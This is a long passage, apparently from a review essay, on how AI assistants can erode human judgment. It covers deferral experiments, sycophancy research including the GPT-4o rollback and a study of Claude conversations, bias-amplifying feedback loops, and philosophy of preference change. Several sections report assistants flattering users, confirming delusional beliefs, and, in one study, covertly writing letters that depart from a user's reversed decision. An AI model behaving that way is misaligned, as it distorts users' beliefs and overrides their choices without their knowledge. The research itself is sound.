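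The conclusion explains only part of the effect, since two-thirds of the lost accuracy did not come back. Larger stakes might have restored more of it, or some people may find it harder to recall their own answer after reading a confident one. The studies also lasted only a few minutes, so they cannot show how years of disuse affect people's ability to reason.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment also suggests that people can recover some of their judgment. Payment and feedback together raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent. But they learned at once whether each answer was right, which rarely happens with important decisions. Ruth may need months to discover that she took the wrong job, and she will never learn how the other one would have turned out.

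### Filtering before thought begins

In these experiments, people read the question for themselves. AI may also influence them earlier, by filtering the material before they consciously think about it. This is System 0, the idea that Gutoreva and colleagues borrowed from Chiriatti and colleagues (2024). Shaw and Nave use the term System 3 for AI reasoning that people can consult or adopt as they answer a question.

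If the proposal is right, the remedies that worked in the experiments will often fail. Paying people encourages them to think harder about the answer they are given, but it does not help them notice an option that the system left out.

System 0 remains untested, and its breadth makes a direct test hard to design. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025) defines it to include all external cognitive supports, such as media and older technologies. By that definition a newspaper is part of System 0, and almost any evidence that presentation affects people would seem to confirm the theory. A useful test needs a prediction that could fail. For example, researchers could show two groups the same job advertisements, arranged differently for each group by an AI system, and ask everyone for a quick choice followed by a considered one. If the arrangement affected the quick choices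 but people corrected for it on reflection, AI filtering would threaten control less than the proposal implies, at least when the AI leaves no options out.

### When deferring is reasonable

People depend on others' judgment all the time. Lack and colleagues draw on the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who holds that a person may treat someone else as an authority if they reasonably judge that the other would reach a more accurate conclusion than they would alone. On a stricter version, the authority's conclusion replaces the person's own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice in this way is sensibly handing over some of their reasoning.

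Lack and colleagues require people to understand what an AI system does. A researcher may reasonably use a chatbot to summarise articles they have already selected if they know that it does not verify claims or find missing literature, and if they check the summary against the originals. Experience also helps people decide how far to trust a machine. For example, they stop relying on a coffee machine that works only half the time. Wharton Executive Education adds that deferring to AI can be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate.

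These conditions suit questions with right answers. Ruth can check how well her assistant estimates journey times, but no record of accuracy could show that it is right about how much her evenings should matter to her. Buijsman and colleagues similarly think that losing some ability to write code may be harmless if the coder produces better work with AI, but that losing control over one's decisions and values is much more serious.

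Even when a question has a right answer, people need to know both how often to defer to an AI and in which cases. Gutoreva and colleagues cite a framework that separates the losses from getting each of these wrong. Reliance loss comes from deferring too often or too rarely overall, while discrimination loss comes from people failing to tell when the AI is better than they are and when it is worse.

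Suppose a person and an AI system both answer 100 questions. Both are right on 65 and both are wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 25, where the AI is right on 20 and the person on 5. The person does best by deferring only on the 20 disagreements where the AI is right.

| What the person does in the 25 disagreements | Right answers out of 100 | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
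| Defers in the 20 cases where the AI is right | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Defers in 20 cases chosen at random | 82 | 0 | 8 |
| Always defers | 85 | 5 | 0 |
| Never defers | 70 | 20 | 0 |

Someone who defers in a random 20 of the 25 cases will, on average, accept the AI's answer in 16 of the 20 cases where it is right and keep their own answer in 1 of the 5 where their own is right, for a total of 65 + 16 + 1 = 82. This person defers exactly as often as they should but still does worse than someone who always defers, so advice to "rely on AI less" would not help them.

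By this standard, people in Shaw and Nave's third experiment were poor at telling right advice from wrong without payment or feedback. They followed advice only 7.6 points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With payment and feedback, the gap grew to 34.5 points, so people had become better at choosing when to defer, not just more suspicious. The film experiments cannot show such an improvement because their advice was nearly always wrong, so any drop in reliance made people more accurate.

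### Supervising work that one no longer does

There is a good case for delegating reasoning, because attention is scarce. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people with 30 seconds per question got 32.6 per cent right without AI. Those who consulted the chatbot at least twice got 71.3 per cent right when its advice was correct and 12.1 per cent right when it was wrong. People can spend the time they save on the decisions that matter most to them. Gutoreva and colleagues cite field research, including work by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), as evidence that AI raises productivity when it complements human judgment, but only if workers can still tell where it helps and where it falls short.

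Critics of delegation reply that people learn to tell the difference by doing the work themselves. The best evidence of lost skill comes from the fractions trials by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, although they measured only a short-term effect on a simple skill. Evidence about experienced professionals is more realistic but less conclusive. Shaw and Nave cite a study of several colonoscopy centres by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) as evidence that regular use of AI can erode doctors' ability to diagnose without it. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could have contributed. Buijsman and colleagues cite research from 2014 in which auditors who had worked mainly with decision-support software were less able to do audit tasks than others with similar experience.

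Interviews and surveys provide weaker support. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who stopped evaluating what AI produced and then relied on it more. One student could not work out an error and resolved it by asking another model. Some students who relied heavily on AI felt they lacked the knowledge to do parts of the work, though they may have lacked it before they used AI. In the survey *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people who agreed that AI had reduced their patience with difficult problems tended to score lower on critical thinking. This could be because AI weakens people's thinking, or because people who find such problems hard turn to AI.

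Most of this evidence is about how well people work without AI, which is a different task from supervising it. Someone who has forgotten long division can still see that a calculator's result is a hundred times too large, but subtler mistakes are harder to spot without the underlying skill. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who did better on a short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were less likely to follow wrong advice. This suggests that catching an AI system's mistakes uses some of the same abilities as solving the problem, although it does not show that those abilities decline when people delegate.

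People can also lose confidence in a skill they still have. Buijsman and colleagues cite studies in which doctors who had relied on AI systems became less confident in their own diagnoses. Such a doctor might notice a mistake and still defer to the AI. As long as the AI is right, a hospital that checks only the results the doctor and AI produce together will not see that the doctor has lost skill or confidence.

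## How approval and repetition reinforce the shift

A doctor who has lost confidence in her own diagnoses will probably consult the AI more often, get less practice and lose still more confidence. User ratings can create a similar loop between an assistant and everyone who uses it. Suppose Ruth complains to her assistant about her head teacher, and it tells her she is entirely right. She likes the answer, gives it a thumbs up and comes back the next evening. The developer collects many ratings like hers, trains the next version to produce answers that get them, and releases it to all its users. If flattering answers get more approval than frank ones, the new version will flatter more, and its users' reactions will help train the version after that.

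The loop runs only if the assistant changes what people think or want, those people approve of it, the developer trains a new system on their approval, and that system pushes its users further in the same direction. Researchers have tested these steps one or two at a time, but none of the studies described here follows the same users through several versions of a system.

A faster loop works without retraining. Ruth's message affects the assistant's reply, which affects her next message, and an assistant with a memory can carry the effects into later conversations. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) call this mutual influence "entanglement" in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*. They conjecture, but do not test, that it causes drift, a gradual and often unnoticed change in how people judge and act.

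### Evidence from ordinary conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for situational disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks: that the assistant would distort the user's beliefs about reality, that the user would leave moral judgments to it, and that the user would leave it decisions or actions that ought to express their own values.

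A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to visiting a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about their own health. This does the patient no harm if the doctor acts in their interest. Disempowerment is actualised when the harm occurs. The researchers looked for signs of this in the conversation, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that the AI had drafted.

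| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% |
| Actualised distortion of beliefs | 0.048% |
| Actualised distortion of actions | 0.018% |
| Actualised distortion of value judgments | None detected |

The researchers also looked for actualised disempowerment in conversations with only moderate potential, so these figures do not mean that 48 of every 76 severe cases led to harm. They consider the actualised figures a lower bound. Someone who sends an AI-drafted message and regrets it the next day may never tell the assistant, and someone who has adopted a false belief usually doesn't know it is false. Most of the users who had acted on distorted beliefs still held them when the conversation ended.

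Errors by the rating model, however, could inflate the figures. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, it would add 0.05 percentage points, more than the entire figure for actualised distortion of beliefs. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on their four-level scale this means that a "moderate" rating counts as agreeing with a "severe" one. They warn against treating the results as precise rates.

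Two of the four authors, including the lead author, listed Anthropic as their affiliation, and Anthropic makes both the assistant they studied and the models that did the rating. The findings do not make the company look good, so bias in its favour is less of a worry, but outsiders cannot check the private conversations. The researchers did publish their prompts, so other developers could run the same analysis on their own assistants.

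The average rates were low, but they varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. Even at the low rate of severe potential for distorted beliefs found for Claude, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with that potential, though other assistants and their users may differ.

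The conversations often looked like the fast loop. When beliefs were at risk, the assistant seldom invented facts and more often endorsed what the user already suspected. In one group of conversations, users described ordinary events such as technical glitches as proof that someone was persecuting them. When they asked whether they were crazy, the assistant endorsed their theory with words like "CONFIRMED", and they made the theory more elaborate. Most groups of conversations with distorted beliefs escalated in this way. When people asked for moral verdicts or messages to send, the pattern was usually stable, and they kept returning for more.

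This is good evidence that assistants endorse false beliefs and that users then build on them, but weaker evidence that the assistants caused the escalation, because a person who feels persecuted may find confirmation anywhere. To know how much the assistants contributed to the escalation, researchers would have to compare these users with similar people who had no assistant.

### What users reward

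Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of risk. So did interactions in which the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. But when users had acted or judged against their own values, the share was well below average.

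The low ratings partly reflect the method, because the researchers often identified those cases by the user's regret. Even so, they suggest that ratings can correct only the harms users recognise. Users in this sample mostly did not recognise that their beliefs were distorted. Alice, whose assistant had soothed away her worries about her diet, would also have given it a thumbs up.

The ratings have other weaknesses as evidence. Only some users leave them, and each rating applies to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a franker answer to the same question.

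Developers more often train a model on the predictions of a preference model, a second model trained on human ratings, than directly on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 3,600 conversations designed to lead an assistant to disempower the user, and kept the 360 most likely to succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated up to 32 answers for each conversation, and the researchers selected the one that the preference model scored highest.

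Giving the preference model more answers to choose from would raise the share of disempowering answers among its picks if it favoured them, and lower the share if it penalised them. In the test, the share barely changed, so the model did not reward disempowerment as strongly as the raw ratings would suggest, but it did not reliably penalise it either. Training on such a model would leave an assistant's existing habits roughly unchanged. The test used artificial conversations and a somewhat inconsistent grader, so it could have missed a small effect in either direction.

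The rated interactions also covered a full year, from late 2024 to late 2025. Over that time the share with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. A loop that was gaining strength would produce this pattern, but so would several other causes:

- **New models:** Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 at about the time of the increase. But the share rose over several months instead of jumping when the models came out.
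- **Different topics:** Users talked more about relationships and other high-risk subjects. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the share also rose within those subjects.
- **Different users or habits:** More vulnerable people may have begun leaving ratings, or people may have become more willing to confide in an assistant.
- **Fewer complaints about other things:** Suppose 50 of 1,000 ratings concern disempowering conversations and 500 concern basic mistakes. If better models halve the basic mistakes, the disempowering share rises from 5 to 6.7 per cent without a single extra case.

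Sharma and colleagues could not separate these causes. Actualised disempowerment also rose during the summer but fell by the end of the year, and a steadily strengthening loop would not obviously explain that decline.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a change in training on user ratings contributed to a visible change in ChatGPT's behaviour. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Within days, users reported that it praised trivial remarks extravagantly and endorsed dangerous decisions. In one widely shared example, it congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

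Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate or warranted. They had already traced it to human ratings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that human raters, and preference models trained on their judgments, sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a truthful one. In explaining the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Williams and Carroll had studied the same kind of training with simulated users.

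OpenAI's explanation is the best available evidence that users' approval can change a deployed system in this way, although it is the company's own account and nobody outside has rerun the training. OpenAI also blamed its own procedures. Its tests before release had not adequately checked for sycophancy, and it had set aside the doubts of some internal testers, so the added reward was one of several causes.

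The episode also shows that people can stop the loop. Many users complained publicly about the flattery, and the company reversed the change within a week. But users noticed the flattery because it was absurd. If an assistant sided with its users only slightly more often than a good friend would, it might never cause such complaints and could keep earning their approval.

### Flattering advice in experiments

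Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested whether people prefer the advice that changes them. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

In the main experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. Compared with the non-sycophantic group, people who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated the AI's answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The experiment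 therefore found two steps of the loop in the same people, who approved of the AI that shifted their judgment.

A companion experiment with 804 people used invented conflicts and found larger effects: 2.04 points on people's belief that they were in the right and 1.45 points on their willingness to repair the relationship. But the non-sycophantic answers matched the forum readers' judgment that the person was wrong. Some of the difference may therefore come from the criticism, and a neutral answer would have been a better comparison.

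*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments that expose people to AI repeatedly. For three weeks, 1,364 people either had no AI or discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. The neutral AI offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. People in both the sycophantic and neutral groups were more willing to ask friends and family for advice than to ask the AI, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group, on a seven-point scale. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people.

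Over the three weeks, people increasingly felt that the AI understood them. This feeling grew faster with the sycophantic AI, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. The experiment therefore supports the idea that repeated flattery makes people attached to its source. But people who used the sycophantic AI did not become more certain of their own views over time, and they were no more certain than the neutral group.

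A separate test by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, casts doubt on Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that sycophantic advice works by making people forget the other side. After one conversation about a conflict, people who talked to a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who talked to a neutral one. The two teams measured different things, so someone could still feel more in the right without blaming the other person more.

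When 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, more than the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI more often said that it gave the most objective advice. Letting users choose an assistant's manner could therefore have much the same result as training it on their ratings, although nearly half of the participants chose one of the other two AIs.

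### How a small bias grows

Flattery can return people's opinions to them in a stronger form, but Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* that this can also happen without any reward for pleasing the user. In their study, 50 people saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people said "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.

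The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and its output was "more sad" 65 per cent of the time. The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. If the answers were random except that 53 per cent of them were "sad", the faces would not help predict them, and a network would match the most answers by choosing "sad" every time. When the researchers trained a network on labels like these, it did that. When they used accurate labels with the same 3-point bias, the network's bias stayed at 3 points.

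A new group of 50 people then did the task with the biased network. They answered first, then saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their initial answers were "more sad" 51 per cent of the time in the first block of trials and 61 per cent in the last. They gave these initial answers before seeing the network's answer for each set of faces, so they were not simply copying it.

Glickman and Sharot also varied what they told people about the source, to find out whether the network's answers or its reputation caused the change. The table shows the average rise in "more sad" answers from each person's starting rate, and how often people changed an answer when the source disagreed with them.

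| Who gave the answers | Who people thought gave them | Rise in "more sad" answers | Changed answer after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| AI | Another person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Another person | 0.9 points (could be chance) | 11% |

Both the answers and the AI label contributed. People gave way at least about twice as often when they believed the disagreement came from an AI, and they learned the most bias when it really did.

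The same process can improve judgment. In another experiment, people estimated what share of moving dots was travelling to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, while a biased algorithm shifted their estimates in the direction of its bias. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both had influenced them equally. People might therefore notice the help they get from an accurate system more readily than the harm from a biased one.

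Glickman and Sharot call their result a feedback loop, but the experiment covers only one cycle. The bias passed from one group of people to a network and then to a different group. They did not train a second network on the second group's answers, so nobody knows whether the bias would have grown again or levelled off. Judging faces in half a second is also very different from choosing a career. In a further experiment with more familiar material, 100 people saw either neutral patterns or pictures of financial managers from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. White men appeared in 85 per cent of its pictures. After seeing them, people more often picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager, while the neutral patterns had no such effect.

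### When opinions lock in

A simple calculation shows when the loop would strengthen a bias over many rounds. Let *b* be the users' average bias. Training multiplies it by *k*, users then move a share *w* of the distance from their own position to the system's, and other influences remove a share *c* of the original bias. These other influences include experience, arguments with friends and competing sources of information. After one round, the new bias is

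*b*′ = *b* × [1 + *w*(*k* − 1) − *c*]

The bias grows if *w*(*k* − 1) is larger than *c*, and shrinks if it is smaller. For example, if training doubles the bias (*k* = 2) and users move a tenth of the way towards the system (*w* = 0.1), the bias grows by 5 per cent a round when *c* is 0.05, but shrinks by 10 per cent a round when *c* is 0.2. If the system copies its users (*k* = 1) and nothing else corrects them (*c* = 0), the bias stays constant. Opinions are then locked in, because the system and its users keep learning them from each other.

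In Glickman and Sharot's first experiment, *k* was about 5, since the network turned a bias of 3 points into one of 15. But participants couldn't ask friends and got no feedback on the right answer, so almost nothing could supply *c*. In ordinary life *c* may be large, which is the best reason to doubt that small biases will keep growing. Even in that experiment, participants corrected much of their initial bias through practice alone before they interacted with the network.

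The system may also weaken the influences that would correct it. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had just discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had talked about it enough. They also expected that it would take more effort for a friend, partner or relative to understand them. Both effects were small, and the three-week study found no reduction in the time people spent with others. But if these effects led people to consult their friends less, *c* would fall as *w* rose.

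One person can also become locked into a belief by treating repeated agreement as new evidence. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her head teacher is trying to force her out. She believes that her assistant is right four times out of five, so each time it agrees with her, she multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. The odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 4 to 9, 16 to 9 and then 64 to 9, so after three agreements she is 88 per cent sure. But if the assistant would have agreed with any suspicion she raised, its agreement is not evidence about the head teacher, and she should still think the chance is 10 per cent.

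Sharma and colleagues found users who reasoned this way, treating each of Claude's endorsements as independent confirmation of a grand identity or mission. Careful reasoning may not prevent this. In a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues (2026), a sufficiently sycophantic assistant could lead even an ideally rational user into a delusion. Neither stopping the assistant from inventing facts nor warning the user removed the effect. The model shows that this is possible in principle, but doesn't measure how often it happens.

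An assistant can also hold people to an opinion they have abandoned. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested how six models respond when a user reverses a decision after a long conversation. A simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing the removal of an employee, then asked the model for a letter or announcement that contradicted the view they had reached together. The models wrote it in 197 of 270 runs, and 71 of those documents contained changes the executive had not requested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 4 of its 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Without the earlier conversation, the five models that Yang could retest complied every time.

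Some of this resistance may be sensible, since the executive gave no reason for the reversal and a good human assistant might have asked for one, but secretly changing the letter is harder to defend. In a further experiment, Yang had 360 people back an imaginary start-up with an assistant's help and later decide to withdraw their money. When the assistant wrote the cancellation letter they had asked for, 53 of 60 people sent it. When it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, 45 of 60 sent that letter and 7 sent a cancellation. Eleven of the 45 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. People given the suspension letter did not see the assistant as trying to change their minds any more than people given the cancellation letter did.

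The assistant in this experiment followed a script, and people could request changes to the letter but not edit it themselves. Many were also unsure of their decision, since 43 per cent of those whose assistant complied later said they would rather suspend the investment. The result still shows how an assistant could keep acting on a remembered preference after the person's own preference has changed. This is the reverse of sycophancy, which gives too much weight to what the user says now. An assistant that remembered Alice's earlier request for healthy food might change her dinner order without telling her, and her sending the order would not prove that she had agreed to the change.

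### From individual shifts to institutions

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition from AI could lead to gradual human disempowerment. As AI systems become better and cheaper than people at more kinds of work, they replace people in the economy, culture and other systems that society depends on. These societal systems have partly served human interests because they needed human participation. For example, a company that depends on its staff has to offer terms they will accept, and may have to drop a project they refuse to work on. As fewer people are involved, this influence weakens, and societal systems may gradually stop serving human values.

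Sharma and colleagues expect that, before AI systems compete with people directly, people who work with AI will compete with people who don't. For example, a newspaper's editors might let an AI assistant draft articles that express values the editors would not have chosen. If this newspaper publishes more at a lower cost, it may drive out rivals whose articles reflect their editors' views more faithfully, even if no editor wants that result.

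The evidence for these steps is uneven. Experiments on co-writing support the claim that an assistant can change the views people express. There is also some evidence that AI is taking over work. *Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged as of May 2026. But writing code is different from deciding what to build, and the figure doesn't show that Anthropic's staff have lost their influence. None of these studies tests whether teams that express their own values less faithfully outcompete other teams, or whether institutions that need people less also serve them less well. Estep also argues, without new data, that companies will hand over control anyway, because they protect, improve and supply their AI systems for ordinary commercial reasons.

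Individual shifts also have to add up to change a society. If 40 per cent of voters used an assistant that switched 2 per cent of them from one party to the other, the gap between the parties would change by 1.6 percentage points, which could decide a close election. But this requires the assistant to push everyone the same way. Sycophancy pushes people further towards what they already think, so its effects might cancel out in an election while leaving people further apart. A bias that all users absorb from one system, like the one in Glickman and Sharot's experiment, would instead make them more alike. Evidence of one effect is therefore not evidence of the other, and the two could partly offset each other. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest that drift could also reach people who use no AI, for instance when one relative's new certainty about politics lowers a whole household's standard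 of evidence, but this too is conjecture.

The figures from Claude conversations are about individuals, so they do little to show that the larger, institutional process of gradual disempowerment has begun. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this process could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. People could see their circumstances accurately, keep their own values and still have no way to influence an economy that no longer needed them. Better chatbots would therefore not necessarily prevent gradual disempowerment.

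People can have influence without working. Most pensioners have left the workforce, yet they vote, own property and often get governments to protect their interests. If citizens kept their votes and owned the companies that run AI systems, they might keep control of institutions in the same way, so replacing workers may not be enough to disempower people. But pensioners live alongside workers whom the state and employers still need, and many of those workers expect to become pensioners themselves. Pensioners' influence is therefore weaker evidence that people would keep control in a society where almost nobody's work is needed, especially if voters also rely on AI systems to tell them how well their institutions serve them.

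## Which changes of preference count as a loss of control

Teachers, friends and therapists also change what people want, often because people ask them to, so a preference shift alone doesn't prove that anyone has lost control. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot shifted people's moral judgments and the shift lasted 14 days. The paper calls this alarming, but a good ethics seminar might have an equally lasting effect, and most people would consider that education rather than a loss of control.

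One way to tell a loss of control from ordinary growth is to compare the change with how the person would have developed without the AI, what they wanted before, what they think afterwards, or what they value most deeply. Another is to examine how the change came about, regardless of the result.

### How the person would have turned out anyway

Any departure from the inaction baseline shows that a system has influenced someone, but that influence is not necessarily harmful. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a system that orders maths exercises so that students learn more. It would be useless if it left the students as they would have been without it. Someone might even ask a recommender system to make them study more mathematics.

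The preferences a person would have developed without the AI, which serve as the baseline, can also be bad. Suppose a man is growing more hostile towards his neighbours, and a chatbot talks him out of it. Under this test he has lost some control, whereas he would have lost none if the chatbot had said nothing. Comparing people's preferences with the ones they started with is no better, because a news service that keeps its readers informed also changes their preferences. A baseline is necessary for measuring influence, but it can't separate good influence from bad.

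### Asking the earlier person

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. He intends to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. He therefore signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the older man can't release her from it. On Parfit's view, memories, intentions and character traits connect a person's earlier and later selves, and these connections weaken over time. As they weaken, a person's younger self may become somewhat like someone else to them.

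This supports a test under which a change is acceptable only if the person would have endorsed it beforehand. The test would explain why Alice's first request for healthy food still seems to matter after she has changed her mind. But the older Russian may have learned something, such as that the peasants would soon lose the land to moneylenders. The test would reject even a change based on such knowledge if the person's earlier, less experienced self would not have endorsed it.

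Parfit also asked whether someone who longed to be a poet when young has any reason to write poems once the longing has gone. Carroll and colleagues adapted the case for their dynamic-reward model. In their version, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but he will dislike being a poet once he is one. According to his original wishes, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though by then he would score each step at −10.

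Parfit offers a way to narrow the test. Some desires are conditional on still being felt later. Someone who wants to swim this evening, for example, usually wants to do so only if they still feel like it then. Other desires, like the Russian's, don't have this condition, so perhaps only they should bind the later person. Parfit also thinks that an earlier desire loses its force if it rested on a value judgment that the person now rejects. But if an AI system caused the rejection, we still need to know whether it did so legitimately.

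### Asking the later person

People often think better of a change after it has happened. A child who hated practising the piano may be grateful at thirty. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul shows why later approval is an unreliable way to judge a change. She imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, love their new lives, and tell you that you can't understand until you try.

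Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. A person deciding whether to have such an experience can't know beforehand what it would be like for them, so they can't give it a value and compare it with the alternatives in the usual way. Paul suggests that they can still choose by asking whether they want to discover who they would become.

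The main reply is that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. They can ask others who have had it, and they can assign probabilities to its possible values. This helps with the decision but does not make the vampires' testimony more reliable. Their enthusiasm may be an effect of the bite, and Bob was just as pleased after his feed turned him into a conspiracy theorist.

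Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, tries to give every self a say. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he compares a person to a group made up of their past, present and future selves, and proposes choosing the option with the highest weighted sum of their values. For example, a woman now gives her present career 8 points and a new one 3. If she stays, her later self will give the old career 6. If she switches, her later self will give the new one 10. With a weight of *w* on the later self and 1 − *w* on the present one, the totals are

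Stay: 8(1 − *w*) + 6*w* = 8 − 2*w*

Switch: 3(1 − *w*) + 10*w* = 3 + 7*w*

Switching is the better choice if *w* is greater than 5/9. The answer depends on the weights and on whether a point means the same to both selves, the difficulty Carroll and colleagues found in Bob's case. An AI system adds another problem because it can affect which later self exists. If it made the woman very easy to please in her new career, it would raise the 10 and strengthen the case for switching.

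People could also judge a change both before and after it happens. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a platform might ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and after any change ask whether they approve of it. A shift that users reject both times is a good candidate for a loss of control. When the two answers differ, the platform has to decide which to believe, and it may earn more by choosing one of them.

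### Wanting to want something

Another possibility is to compare a new preference with the person's own wishes about which desires should move them. In his 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict who wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt calls the wish for a particular desire to govern one's actions a second-order volition. Course notes from Pomona College explain that the addict's will is not free because it is not the will he wants. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who has no second-order volitions and doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act.

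On this account, a feed weakens people's control if it keeps them scrolling at two in the morning while they wish they wanted to stop. That seems right, but critics asked what gives second-order desires their authority. If they need support from a third-order desire, that desire needs support too, and so on without end. Frankfurt first answered that a person can end this regress with a "decisive commitment". Later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he appealed to satisfaction, meaning the person feels no restlessness or resistance about what moves them. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, accepts that both answers stop the regress but argues that neither gives sufficient grounds for being a person in Frankfurt's sense.

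Frankfurt's appeal to satisfaction is especially problematic when AI influences a person's desires, because a soothing assistant is good at removing restlessness. It could change a person's first-order desires, calm their objections, and leave them with the harmony that Frankfurt's theory requires. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) separates structural theories like Frankfurt's, which rely on how a person's desires fit together, from procedural theories such as those of Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele. A procedural theory can take account of how the desires came to fit together.

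In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster explains why the history of a preference matters. A fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour, and his desires then fit his circumstances. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. They adjust to the available options through a process that the person neither chooses nor notices, unlike deliberately learning to want less. They also tend to reverse if the option becomes available again, whereas a dislike acquired by tasting the grapes would remain. Elster used the idea against utilitarianism, because satisfying people's wants is a poor measure of justice if a lack of options produced those wants.

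Donald Bruckner replied in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. For example, someone who can no longer run after an injury benefits from coming to love swimming. Bruckner separates the good cases from the bad by whether the person endorses the preference. This test works for the swimmer, but an AI system that has narrowed a person's options may also have shaped their endorsement.

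An AI system could try to infer what people would want if they knew more and thought harder, instead of relying on what they endorse now. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that this approach covers people who are learning what they wanted all along. The approach does not cover genuine value change, in which even a well-informed person comes to value something new. Someone who gives up their religion after years of thought may hold values that match none of their former deepest ones, even though this may be the most considered decision of their life.

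One possible test for a loss of control is whether the new values are reasonable. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, contrasts theories on which autonomous people can hold any values they accept on their own with theories that require the capacity to revise one's values in the light of objective or fully reasonable ones. The second kind of theory could explain why a contented recruit to an extremist group has lost something. But someone would have to decide which values are reasonable, and an AI company that did this for its users would gain considerable control over them.

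### How the change came about

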